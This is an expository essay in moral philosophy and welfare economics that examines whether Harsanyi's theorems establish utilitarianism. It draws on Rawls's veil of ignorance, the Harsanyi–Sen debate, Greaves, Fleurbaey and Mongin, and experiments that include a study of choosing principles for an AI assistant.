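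Harsanyi thought that comparisons of people's utilities need not have an objective basis. He drew an analogy with probability. A rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she has too little evidence to do so objectively. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial planner must likewise act as if she compared people's utilities.

In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel defends Harsanyi by treating the weights as dimensional constants, which have units, instead of as pure numbers. Prices on a shopping bill work the same way. If apples cost $3 a kilogram and milk costs $2 a litre, two kilograms of apples and a litre of milk come to $8, and we can add up the bill without asking whether a kilogram is more than a litre. If we weigh the apples in grams, the price becomes $0.003 a gram and the total stays the same.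 The weights likewise convert Ann's and Bob's well-being into social value, so the sum contains only social value.

As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the substitution proof supports Nebel because it adds up social values and never adds Ann's good directly to Bob's. But a planner can't look up the value of a banana for Bob the way a shopper looks up the price of milk; she must decide it herself. If well-being cannot be compared between people, she can't justify a weight of 0.6 for Bob by saying that he would gain more than Ann.

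If levels of well-being can be compared between people, she has much less to decide. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. So if one of Ann and Bob is at a high level and the other at a low one, it doesn't matter which of them is at the high level. Raising Ann from low to high must therefore add exactly as much to the social sum as raising Bob from low to high. Since this holds for every pair of levels, one utility function can serve for both people, with equal weights. The only comparisons we assumed were of levels, but the theorem also gives us a common unit, though this doesn't settle whether that unit measures amounts of well-being.

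### Two ways to fix the weights

A planner who can't compare levels could look for formal conditions that determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and derive relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 to 1 and weights everyone equally. Their conditions show what one has to give up to get this result. They assume that the social ranking satisfies expected utility theory and the Pareto principle, and that it stays the same when people exchange preferences. They then consider two further requirements that they find in Arrow's work.

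- The ranking of the options on the menu must not depend on what people think of options off the menu.
- Removing options from the menu must not change the ranking of the rest.

No rule can meet all five conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of the last two. In the first version of their theorem, removing an option must leave the ranking unchanged only if, for each person, some lottery over the remaining options is as good as the removed option. Each person's scale then runs from their worst to their best option on the menu. In the second version, they weaken the other condition in a similar way, and each scale covers every possible option, whether or not it is on the menu. For n people, both versions require at least 2n + 4 possible options.

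The main step in the proof, which resembles step 3, compares options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else, such as a banana for Ann alone and a banana for Bob alone. Peitler and Schlag show that the planner must be indifferent between them, because swapping Ann's and Bob's preferences has the same effect as swapping the two options. Each option gives one person a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, so its social value is that person's weight, and the weights must be equal.

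Their example from Pearce counts strongly against the first version. A teacher must choose between two options for five children. Under one, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the menu contains only these options, every child's scale runs from 0 for the worse option to 1 for the better. The extra toys then total 4 and the cure totals 1, so the teacher must let the fifth child die. The second version can also take account of possible outcomes in which one of the other four dies. Compared with those outcomes, one extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, so the cure totals nearly 5 and the extra toys total 4.

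Peitler and Schlag also apply the second version to prices. A firm that can tell students from adults charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law required a single price, the firm would charge $30. Economists usually measure the benefit to customers by consumer surplus, which is the most they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Students' scaled utility | Adults' scaled utility |
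|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The single price gives the larger total surplus, but if there are as many students as adults, separate prices give the larger sum of scaled utilities. Over the whole range of prices, the adults' surplus varies about six times as much as the students', so each dollar of it counts about a sixth as much. Such scaling always assumes that going from the worst price to the best matters as much to a student as to an adult.

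Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks instead whether we could infer a planner's weights from her choices. If she ranks prospects by a weighted sum of utilities, we cannot, because doubling Bob's utilities and halving his weight gives the same ranking. But we can infer the weights if only the individuals have to satisfy expected utility theory, and the planner may violate it when prospects involve trade-offs between people.

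Suppose the planner considers every weight for Ann between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to Bob, and scores each prospect by the lowest weighted sum of expected utilities. The lowest sum always gives the worse-off person a weight of 0.6. A unit of utility for Ann therefore counts one and a half times as much as a unit for Bob when she is worse off, and two thirds as much when he is. We can find the point where the planner switches between these rates, and at that point Ann and Bob have the same utility on the planner's scale. If we doubled Bob's numbers, the switch would come where his number was twice Ann's, and no rule of this kind would produce the same choices with the new numbers.

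Mononen proves that, under two conditions, the planner's choices determine both the range of weights and a common scale of utility. First, it must be possible to change any person's utility without changing anyone else's. Second, any redistribution that helps one person and harms another must change the social value in at least one situation. A weighted sum fails the second condition because a redistribution whose weighted gains and losses cancel never changes the sum. A mixture of the average utility and the lowest utility meets it, however little weight the lowest has. Whether the method extends to other kinds of rule remains an open question.

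Even where the method works, it shows only how the planner compares Ann with Bob. If the planner overestimates how well off Bob is, she will start to favour Ann while Bob is still worse off, and the scale we infer from her choices will contain the same error.

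## What would people choose if they did not know who they would be?

A planner might judge Bob's situation more carefully if she might become Bob. In 1953, two years before his aggregation theorem, Harsanyi used this idea in a different argument for utilitarianism. An impartial observer must choose between policies X and Y without knowing whether she will be Ann or Bob. She has an equal chance of being either, so each policy is a gamble over whose life she will live. If she satisfies expected utility theory, she picks the policy with the higher expected utility.

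Her extended preferences, which compare being one person with being another, put Ann's and Bob's lives on one scale. Suppose she assigns being Ann a utility of 10 under policy X and 6 under policy Y, and being Bob a utility of 2 under X and 5 under Y. With an equal chance of being either person, she expects a utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 from X and 5.5 from Y, so she chooses X. In a society of n people, she has a 1/n chance of living each life, so she ranks policies by average utility. As long as both policies involve the same people, ranking them by total utility gives the same result.

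The economist William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945. He imagined someone choosing which economy to join, with an equal chance of taking any member's position. Vickrey's chooser doesn't know her income but keeps her own tastes. In 1955 Harsanyi added that the observer must judge each person's position by that person's tastes. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, considers this a real improvement, because someone who judges every position by her own tastes is not very impartial.

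### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined parties behind a "veil of ignorance" who choose principles for the basic institutions of a society without knowing their own place in it, their talents or what they value in life. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they don't assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. They compare positions by shares of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which Rawls thought people would want whatever their other aims.

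Rawls argued that the parties would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities. They would then allow inequalities in income and wealth only if these benefited the worst off, a condition he called the difference principle. He compared their reasoning to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. If the numbers in our example measured shares of primary goods, maximin would select Y.

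Rawls thought maximin suited this choice because the parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, can secure an acceptable minimum, and might face intolerable lives under other principles. He did not recommend it for everyday gambles. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin leads to absurd choices because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. In his example, a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago would have to stay, because the flight to Chicago might crash.

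Rawls's supporters can answer that he meant the principle for a society's institutions, not job offers. But we can apply Harsanyi's objection to institutions too. Suppose one arrangement gives 999,999 people a level of 10 and one person a level of 2, while another gives everyone a level of 3. Maximin selects the second. An observer with an equal chance of being anyone would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending up at 2, and would need to be extraordinarily cautious to reject the first arrangement because of that risk.

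This reply assumes that the observer may treat every position as equally likely. According to Mongin, Harsanyi argues for this in two steps, moving from impartiality to ignorance and then from ignorance to equal chances. The second step relies on the principle of insufficient reason, that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we know nothing that favours any of them. A familiar objection is that the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we know nothing about how a traveller arrived, we could give land and sea a half each, or road, rail and sea a third each. Dividing the possibilities by person is more natural, but counting each person once already looks like a decision to treat people equally.

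*Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kis 2002) argues that Rawls's veil depends on primary goods being neutral between different ways of life, but cannot guarantee that they are. *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer 2004) objects that Rawls hides even the distribution of preferences in society from the parties behind the veil. Rawls feared that parties who knew this distribution would favour the most common preferences. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer think this fear is misplaced, because people with the same preferences must receive the same amount, which limits how much each member of a large group can get. In their view, hiding preferences biases the choice towards Rawls's own focus on primary goods.

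### A different sum for every observer

Even if everyone assumes an equal chance of being each person, Harsanyi's argument doesn't give them all the same ranking. Two observers can both accept Ann's preferences when they imagine being Ann, and Bob's when they imagine being Bob, but still disagree about how Bob's life compares with Ann's.

| | Being Ann under X and Y | Being Bob under X and Y | Average under X and Y |
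|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 10 and 6 | 2 and 5 | 6 and 5.5 |
| Second observer | 10 and 6 | 4 and 10 | 7 and 8 |

The first observer chooses X and the second chooses Y. Both are impartial in Harsanyi's sense, and neither has misunderstood what Ann or Bob wants. Mongin proves that a common formula requires the further assumption that all observers have the same extended preferences. Without it, each observer ranks policies by her own average. He calls this weaker result the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem.

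Harsanyi thought psychological laws would bring observers into agreement. Mongin replies that such laws would at most let everyone make the same predictions. Two observers may agree that wealth satisfies a banker's preferences more fully than poverty satisfies a shoemaker's, yet one of them may still prefer to be the shoemaker. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which the worried banker would like to be poor and lighthearted, while the shoemaker would like to be rich and worried, even though each understands the other's life perfectly well.

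One could instead start from numbers that measure how well off people are, and claim that fully informed observers would agree on those numbers. But then we would no longer be deriving them from preferences, and we would need another reason to average them.

Mongin also constructs a version that does not assume equal chances. Each observer assigns her own probability to being each person, and we can infer these probabilities by comparing her choices under the veil with her choices among gambles that have stated odds. Suppose the first observer thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of being Bob. X is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 to her and Y is worth 5.4, so she switches to Y. This version determines the weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities, but the weights are usually unequal and vary between observers.

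It is hard to see why Bob should count for more just because an observer thinks she is likely to be him. Mongin accepts that the result may seem unpalatable, but he argues that if we require equal chances because people deserve equal treatment, we have assumed much of what the argument was supposed to prove. I think a utilitarian should accept this and defend equal treatment as a separate moral premise. The observer's preferences among gambles would still explain why we add up people's well-being, but not why we give everyone equal weight.

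### Accidents of birth and life chances

The observer faces an imaginary lottery over who she will be, while Ann and Bob face real risks in their lives. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) call the first kind of risk an accident of birth and the second a life chance. Harsanyi treats the two kinds of risk as equivalent.

Suppose a school has one scholarship and can either give it to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. Each would have a utility of 1 with the scholarship and 0 without it. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, has a 50 per cent chance of the scholarship in both cases, and so is indifferent. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives Bob a chance.

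Grant and colleagues keep most of Harsanyi's assumptions. The observer accepts each person's preferences about life chances, everyone satisfies expected utility theory for those risks, and the observer satisfies its main condition for accidents of birth. But she need not treat the two kinds of risk alike. They show that, if the policies also involve enough conflict between people's preferences, she ranks them by

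p × f(Ann's expected utility) + q × g(Bob's expected utility)

where p and q are her chances of being Ann and Bob, and f and g are increasing functions. If both functions are straight lines, this is again a weighted sum of utilities. If both take square roots, the observer prefers the coin toss.

| Policy | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
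| Give it to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Taking square roots also reverses the choice between X and Y, as it did in the first section. The observer behind the veil no longer has to choose the policy with the larger average, even though she still has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob.

The formula can also allow for different attitudes to risk. Suppose the observer thinks Ann and Bob would be equally well off with the scholarship and equally well off without it, but Ann is more comfortable with uncertainty. The observer might then prefer to face the coin toss as Ann. She can express this by taking the square root of Ann's utility of 0.5, which gives 0.71, and leaving Bob's at 0.5. Grant and colleagues prove that she uses the same function for both people only if she is indifferent about which of them faces such a risk. She uses straight-line functions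 only if she is indifferent between life chances and accidents of birth.

Harsanyi defended that indifference by saying "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each individual. But this lottery exists only in the observer's imagination. If the school gives Ann the scholarship, Bob never has a chance of getting it. A utilitarian can still argue that real chances matter only for the outcomes they produce, but has to assume this as a premise because it doesn't follow from the veil.

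### Does the veil favour the disadvantaged?

Roemer criticized the veil of ignorance itself in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* (2002), and he and Moreno-Ternero later corrected an error in that article. They examine what a self-interested person would choose behind the veil if some people need more money than others to live equally well.

Suppose Ann and Bob must share $100, and Bob has a disability that means he always needs twice as much money as Ann to be as well off. If he gets $40, he is as well off as Ann would be with $20. An observer with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob converts Bob's money into the amount that would make Ann equally well off, then chooses the split that maximises expected utility. If the observer is indifferent to risk, she gives everything to Ann, because each dollar produces twice as much well-being for Ann as for Bob.

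How much she gives Bob depends on how strongly she dislikes risk. In the table, m is Ann's money or the equivalent of Bob's.

| Observer's utility | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| m (indifferent to risk) | $100 | $0 |
| Square root of m | $67 | $33 |
| Logarithm of m | $50 | $50 |
| −1/m | $41 | $59 |
| Maximin | $33 | $67 |

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer define priority in such cases as giving the disabled person at least as much money as the able one. The first two observers violate it. They explain that a prudent person may most want to avoid having Ann's abilities without the money to use them.

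They get a similar result from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's version of the veil, in which people know their own attitudes to risk but not their talents. Everyone starts with equal purchasing power and buys insurance against being born with a disability. If both people's utilities are square roots of money, Ann again ends up with two thirds of the total and Bob with one third.

One could defend the veil by arguing that people would be very cautious when their whole lives are at stake. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer doubt this, because real people often risk their lives. But the table shows that an observer need not be extremely cautious to give Bob priority. With logarithmic utility, she already gives him as much as Ann, which is enough, and if she is more cautious she gives him more. With an elasticity of 1.4, the figure OMB chose for its income weights, she would give him about $55.

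The result also depends on what kind of disadvantage Bob has. Suppose he must spend $20 on equipment, after which each dollar does as much for him as for Ann. Any observer who dislikes risk would then give Bob $60 and Ann $40, leaving each with $40 for other things. The conflict with priority is therefore less general than the first example suggests. It arises when a disability makes each further dollar less useful.

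Moreno-Ternero and Roemer also show that Harsanyi's observer usually has no consistent preferences if levels of well-being are comparable. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a middle level of well-being and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a high level and a 40 per cent chance of a low one, while Bob is indifferent when the chance of the high level is 50 per cent. If the observer puts the low level at 0 and the high level at 1 for both people, the middle level is worth 0.6 on Ann's preferences and 0.5 on Bob's, so she cannot also treat them as equally well off at that level. Grant and colleagues' functions can remove this inconsistency, because f(0.6) can equal g(0.5). Moreno-Ternero and Roemer instead suggest finding the division that each person's attitude to risk would support, and then averaging these divisions.

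In 2004 they accepted the veil as a model of impartiality, but argued that justice also requires solidarity. Under their solidarity conditions, everyone gains when there is more money to share, and if someone falls ill, any extra help comes from everyone else. Combined with impartiality and a rule that a disabled person must not end up better off than an able one, these conditions would give Bob between $50 and $67 in the first example. By 2008, in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, they had concluded that we should reject the veil as a tool for discovering what justice requires.

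I don't think the examples justify that conclusion by themselves. They show that we cannot hold all three of these claims together: that prudent choice behind Harsanyi's or Dworkin's veil determines what is just, that prudent people may be only mildly averse to risk, and that Bob must always get at least as much as Ann. A utilitarian can reject the third. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer acknowledge that they assume priority without defending it. Their argument is more damaging to egalitarians who hoped to derive priority from impartiality and self-interest, because it shows that these egalitarians need a further moral premise.

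The conflict can also disappear if the veil hides more. Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2021), in *Taxation behind the veil of ignorance*, consider people whose incomes depend only on inborn talent. The observer doesn't know whose attitude to risk she will have or which income she will receive, and the two are independent. She must choose a tax that raises a fixed sum, and under some further conditions she chooses one that falls on the highest incomes first and brings them down to a common level. If incomes are 10, 6 and 0 and the tax must raise 6, the first two people pay 5 and 1 and are left with 5 each.

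This favours people with low incomes, but it does not solve Bob's problem. In Ju and Moreno-Ternero's model, talent affects how much people earn but is unrelated to how much they benefit from money. They find that the earlier conflict with priority can return if each talent is paired with a particular utility function. They also assume that taxes don't affect how much people work.

### What people choose in experiments

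Harsanyi and Rawls made claims about what rational people would choose, and researchers have put similar choices to real people. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income each would receive. The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average while either guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The researchers then assigned incomes by lot and paid the students accordingly.

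Most groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income. These results favour neither Harsanyi's average nor Rawls's difference principle. Under the rule most groups chose, the choice between X and Y depends on the level of the floor. A floor of 4 excludes X, because Bob has only 2, but a floor of 1 allows X, which has the higher average.

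In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant in a harvesting game. The assistant could give priority to the worst-off players or try to increase the group's total harvest. Some participants knew their position in the group and others did not. Their choices had real consequences for them, which gave them a reason to answer sincerely.

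Participants behind the veil clearly preferred an assistant that gave priority to the worst off, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Weidinger PNAS Study*, an online summary. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this preference, which seemed to come from a greater concern for fairness. Weidinger and colleagues also found that people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. The results held whether participants read a description of the game or played it.

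The participants in the two sets of experiments had different options, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Someone who prefers a guaranteed floor might choose to help the worst off if the only alternative is a higher total. Weidinger and colleagues told PsyPost that their results might change in other applications of AI, and that researchers should test the veil in more regions and cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

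Harsanyi's observer cares only about the life she might have, so she needs no concern for fairness. If participants help the worst off because they think it is fair, they are making a moral judgement that her theory does not require. The experiment then supports using the veil to encourage people to think about fairness, but it is weak evidence of what prudent self-interest would recommend. The stakes are also much smaller than a lifetime's income or health, so participants may be more or less cautious than they would be behind Rawls's veil.

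Choices can also be unjust. If every group in an experiment gave Bob nothing because his disability made money less useful to him, we could still ask whether they had treated him fairly. Choices are stronger evidence of which rule people would accept and keep to. Participants stood by their choice after learning what they would lose by it, which matters for that question.

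## Do Harsanyi's theorems establish utilitarianism?

Harsanyi believed that his aggregation theorem and his impartial-observer theorem both justified utilitarianism. But the theorems yield a sum of VNM utilities, whereas Bentham and his followers wanted to add up well-being. In the 1970s Sen objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think the two sums were the same, and Weymark later developed the objection. *Lessons from economics* traces mistakes of this kind to the word "utility", which economists use both for how good things are for a person and for a number that represents the person's preferences.

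Ann's VNM utility and her well-being may rank outcomes in the same order but differ in the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose policy X gives Ann and Bob VNM utilities of 10 and 2, Y gives them 6 and 5, and Z gives them 7 and 6. If both people have equal weight, Harsanyi's planner ranks Z first with 13, then X with 12 and Y with 11. Whether a utilitarian would agree depends on how well-being relates to VNM utility.

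| Well-being is | Total well-being under X, Y and Z | Utilitarian ranking | What Harsanyi's planner adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to VNM utility | 12, 11 and 13 | Z, X, Y | Well-being |
| its square | 104, 61 and 85 | X, Z, Y | Square roots of well-being |
| its square root | 4.6, 4.7 and 5.1 | Z, Y, X | Squares of well-being |

In the second row Harsanyi's planner is a prioritarian, because adding up square roots gives more weight to gains for the worse off. In the third row she favours the better off. Ann, Bob and the planner make the same choices in all three rows, so Harsanyi's premises cannot determine which row is correct.

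Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes both theorems as arguments for "weighted utilitarian" rules. He also points out that the planner's formula would no longer be a plain sum if it used one of the other functions that represent Ann's preferences equally well. Roemer (2008), in *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian*, adds that utilitarianism makes no sense without comparisons of well-being between people, which VNM utility does not provide. In his view, Harsanyi mistook a mathematical sum for a moral doctrine. If we can compare levels of well-being, we can partly answer Roemer, because the principle of impartiality then gives everyone the same utility function and equal weights. This doesn't answer Sen, since that function may still be any of the three in the table.

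Harsanyi replied that Sen would have planners maximise a sum of VNM utilities while refusing to call those utilities a measure of welfare. He considered this an elaborate "camouflage operation". But whether VNM utilities are called a measure of welfare matters when someone measures well-being in another way. A health ministry that adds up years of healthy life without asking anyone about gambles can appeal to Harsanyi's theorems only if its total agrees with the sum of VNM utilities.

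### Do gambles measure how much is at stake?

Broome doubts that people's intuitive idea of how much better one life is than another is exact enough for utilitarians. He proposes that gambles can supply an exact one. Suppose an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for Ann as an apple for certain. Broome compares this to a pair of scales on which a banana and a coconut in one pan balance two identical apples in the other. The natural reading is that the apple is better for Ann than the coconut by as much as the banana is better for her than the apple. On this proposal, Bernoulli's hypothesis, which equates ratios of VNM utility differences with ratios of well-being differences, holds by definition.

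But if amounts of well-being already have a meaning, the hypothesis makes a substantial claim. It implies that an even chance of 100 or 0 units of well-being is just as good for Ann as a certain 50, which Broome himself finds implausible at first sight. If her VNM utility is instead the square root of her well-being, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and is only as good for her as a certain 25.

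Harsanyi's planner must then treat inequality in the same way. An outcome with Ann at 100 and Bob at 0 is as good as one with both at 25, because the square roots add up to 10 in both cases. Broome points out this link between avoiding risk and avoiding inequality in *General and Personal Good*. Under Harsanyi's premises, the planner is utilitarian if people are neutral towards risks to well-being, and prioritarian if they are cautious about them.

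One could therefore complete Harsanyi's argument by showing that risk neutrality is correct. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that his premises and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, which they find incredible. But if everyone must share one attitude, they say, neutrality seems privileged because of its symmetry. This argument is weak, because everyone could equally well share a mild degree of caution. A reader who finds the shared attitude incredible may also prefer to reject one of the premises that imply it.

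Ng (1999) defends Harsanyi more directly. He argues that VNM utility and subjective utility are the same thing apart from the zero point, which makes no difference when every outcome contains the same people.

### Was there a fact to get wrong?

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that the dispute is about the meaning of a word. She imagines a team that must carry cubic packages through doorways of different widths. Everyone knows what it means for one cube to be bigger than another. But the question of whether a cube that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide has no answer, because "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume.

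Greaves thinks that "well-being" was in a similar position before the 1940s. Utilitarians agreed well enough about which lives were better, and perhaps roughly about the sizes of some differences, but their usage didn't determine one exact scale. Harsanyi then chose the scale that gambles provide. She compares this to how physicists redefined "mass". Newtonians held that mass does not vary with velocity and that momentum is mass times velocity. According to special relativity, no single quantity meets both conditions, so modern textbooks define "mass" as a quantity that meets one of them.

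Greaves sets out three possibilities. If "well-being" always referred to a scale that matches VNM utility, Harsanyi's premises establish at least weighted utilitarianism. If it always referred to a different scale, the premises refute utilitarianism. If it was indeterminate between such scales, Harsanyi made a vague doctrine precise and proved the precise version, and he can be criticised only for not explaining that he was doing this. Greaves tentatively favours the third possibility but does not exclude the first.

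She chooses between them by asking which scale would make most of what people say about well-being true, and which is least artificial. The VNM scale does well on the first test because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for a person's sake, so it must be connected somehow to how much is at stake. The square of VNM utility looks artificial unless someone can find another reason to care about it.

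Greaves also rejects the views about meaning that Harsanyi and Sen may have relied on. Harsanyi sometimes seems to assume that a concept needs its own measurement procedure, but "mass" and "force" do not have separate ones. Sen wrote that his welfare numbers reflected introspection, but feeling that a word has a definite meaning doesn't give it one.

Her defence creates a problem for utilitarians. If the word was indeterminate, Bentham's claim was never definitely true, and Harsanyi proved one version of it. Someone who made the word precise in a different way could accept all of Harsanyi's premises and arrive at prioritarianism. How serious this problem is depends largely on whether anyone can name another scale worth using.

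### Measures that do not use gambles

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list six ways to measure well-being without gambles. The first three and the last begin by assigning 0 to one outcome, state or level and 1 to a good one.

| What to find out | Resulting number | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How many people must reach outcome x for this to be as good as one person reaching the good outcome | 1/n for n people | Well-being adds up across people |
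| How many years in state x are as good as one year in the good state | 1/n for n years | Well-being adds up over time |
| How much pleasure, with no achievement, would make a life as good as x | n for n units of pleasure | Pleasure and achievement contribute independently |
| How many just-noticeable steps of pleasure separate x from none | n for n steps | Only pleasure matters, and every step is equal |
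| How fast certain neurons fire, or how much of a hormone is present | The physical quantity | Only pleasure matters, and the physical change has the same value in all circumstances |
| Whether moving from neutral to x is as good as moving from x to the good outcome | 1/2 if it is | People can rank changes consistently |

The first method cannot be used to argue for utilitarianism because it already adds up people's well-being. The second rules out the possibility that an extra year is worth less in a long life than in a short one. Greaves objects to counting steps of pleasure because there may be many more distinguishable steps between two very happy states than between two unhappy ones, even if the difference between the unhappy states matters just as much. A measure taken from the brain could fail for the same reason, and nobody yet knows whether happiness has a suitable physical basis.

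Ranking changes in well-being is a better candidate because it assumes nothing about what well-being consists of. Bob's fondness for risk gave $50 a utility of 0.2 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100, so the second $50 adds four times as much utility as the first. If he says, after reflection, that the first $50 would improve his life more, his judgement about changes conflicts with his VNM scale.

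A defender of Harsanyi could say that Bob's gambles are bad for him, and that VNM utility should represent what is good for him instead of what he prefers. But if she calls the gambles bad because the first $50 does Bob more good, she is using a judgement about amounts of well-being to correct his preferences between gambles. Those amounts would then have some meaning independently of gambles. Greaves herself treats it as a platitude that $100 improves a person's life more when they are very poor than when they are comfortably off.

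Such platitudes are too rough to determine a scale, and it is unclear how far people's judgements about changes are independent of their views about risk. Sen's side has a possible method of measurement but no agreed results, while Harsanyi's side has a precise method but needs a reason to treat its results as amounts of well-being. The indeterminacy Greaves describes may be real but narrower than she suggests, if some scales, including some people's VNM scales, are inconsistent with judgements about changes.

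### If there is an independent measure

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, address Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of the utilities he added. They suppose that such a concept exists and that a classical utilitarian uses it to rank riskless outcomes by total well-being. They then assume that she can extend this ranking to prospects in a way that meets the two conditions Harsanyi imposed on every planner. The extended ranking must satisfy expected utility theory and treat two prospects as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them.

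They prove that each person's well-being must then be a VNM utility for that person. The main idea is visible with Ann and Bob.

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the value the planner gives an outcome is one part that depends on Ann's VNM utility plus another that depends on Bob's.
2. As a utilitarian she ranks outcomes by total well-being, so outcomes with the same total have the same value.
3. Raise Ann's well-being from 3 to 4 while Bob stays at 2. The total goes from 5 to 6.
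4. Now raise Ann from 1 to 2 while Bob stays at 4. The total again goes from 5 to 6, so the value must rise by the same amount as before.
5. Bob's part did not change in either case. Ann's part, and with it her VNM utility, must therefore rise as much between 3 and 4 as between 1 and 2.

The same reasoning applies to steps of other sizes, so equal gains in Ann's well-being are equal gains in her VNM utility. Any planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. The weights can differ between people, which Fleurbaey and Mongin accept as a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. The proof also requires people's levels of well-being to vary independently enough for comparisons like those in steps 3 and 4.

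If VNM utility is the square root of well-being, Ann and Bob are each indifferent between a certain well-being of 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. A planner who maximises expected total well-being is not indifferent. She prefers a coin toss that puts both at 100 or both at 0 to a certain 25 for each, because the expected total is 100 rather than 50. She could take the square root of each total before averaging, which would give both prospects a score of about 7.1. But a coin toss that gives one person 100 and the other 0 would then score 10 and beat 25 for each, although both people are again indifferent. Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof implies that no other adjustment to the totals would work.

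Fleurbaey and Mongin's result shows that if utilitarianism is compatible with Harsanyi's conditions, VNM utility measures well-being. Prioritarians who accept those conditions can reply that VNM utility does not measure well-being, so utilitarianism is incompatible with the conditions and must be false. Fleurbaey and Mongin do not claim to rule out this argument, since they set out to answer Sen, not to prove utilitarianism. They think no utilitarian would reject the conditions as irrelevant, and that critics should instead ask whether the conditions are attractive.

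Greaves objects instead that, in theorems of this kind, a symbol for "true" well-being is uninterpreted mathematics until someone says what it measures. But Sen's objection also depends on such an interpretation, so Fleurbaey and Mongin are entitled to assume the measure when they answer him.

### Adding up without probabilities

Harsanyi's third argument uses a theorem that the economist Marcus Fleming published in 1952, and Harsanyi held that critics would have to defeat all three arguments. The theorem doesn't involve gambles. Its main premise is separability, the condition that unaffected people have no influence on which outcome is better. Fleming thought this allowed us to disregard our ignorance of people we cannot affect, such as present-day Martians or people in the distant future. Both he and Harsanyi stressed that a choice can affect someone whose income stays the same, if having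 less than others makes her worse off.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with three people who each like one kind of fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob bananas and Cat coconuts.

1. Choose a small amount of apple. Giving it to Ann when she has none is the first increment.
2. Find the amount of banana that would do exactly as much good overall if Bob, who has none, received it instead. This is Bob's first increment.
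3. Find the further amount of banana that would again do as much good as Ann's first increment. Continue in this way for Bob, and do the same for Cat with coconuts.
4. Use Bob's first increment to measure out Ann's second, third and later ones.
5. Take an outcome in which Ann has one increment, Bob two and Cat one. Replace Bob's two with two more for Cat, then replace Cat's three with three more for Ann. Every exchange leaves the outcome equally good, so it is as good as one in which Ann has four increments and the others have nothing.
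6. Convert any other outcome in the same way. The better outcome is the one that leaves Ann with more increments.

Separability lets us compare Ann's increment with Bob's without knowing how many coconuts Cat has, and the comparison stays valid throughout step 5. An egalitarian may reject separability because helping Ann instead of Bob could widen or narrow the gap, depending on how much Cat has. The theorem also requires at least three people, a complete and consistent ranking, and no sudden jumps in value.

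The result is a sum of increments that are equal in moral value but need not be equal in well-being. Suppose a person with one increment has a well-being of 1, a person with two has 4 and a person with three has 9. The first increment adds 1 to well-being and the third adds 5, so a planner who counts them equally is a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's well-being. For a utilitarian planner, every increment contains the same amount of well-being. Both planners satisfy separability. Suppose Ann has 10 and Bob has 2 under option X, Ann has 6 and Bob has 5 under option Y, and Cat is equally well off under both. The utilitarian chooses X and the prioritarian chooses Y, whatever Cat's level of well-being.

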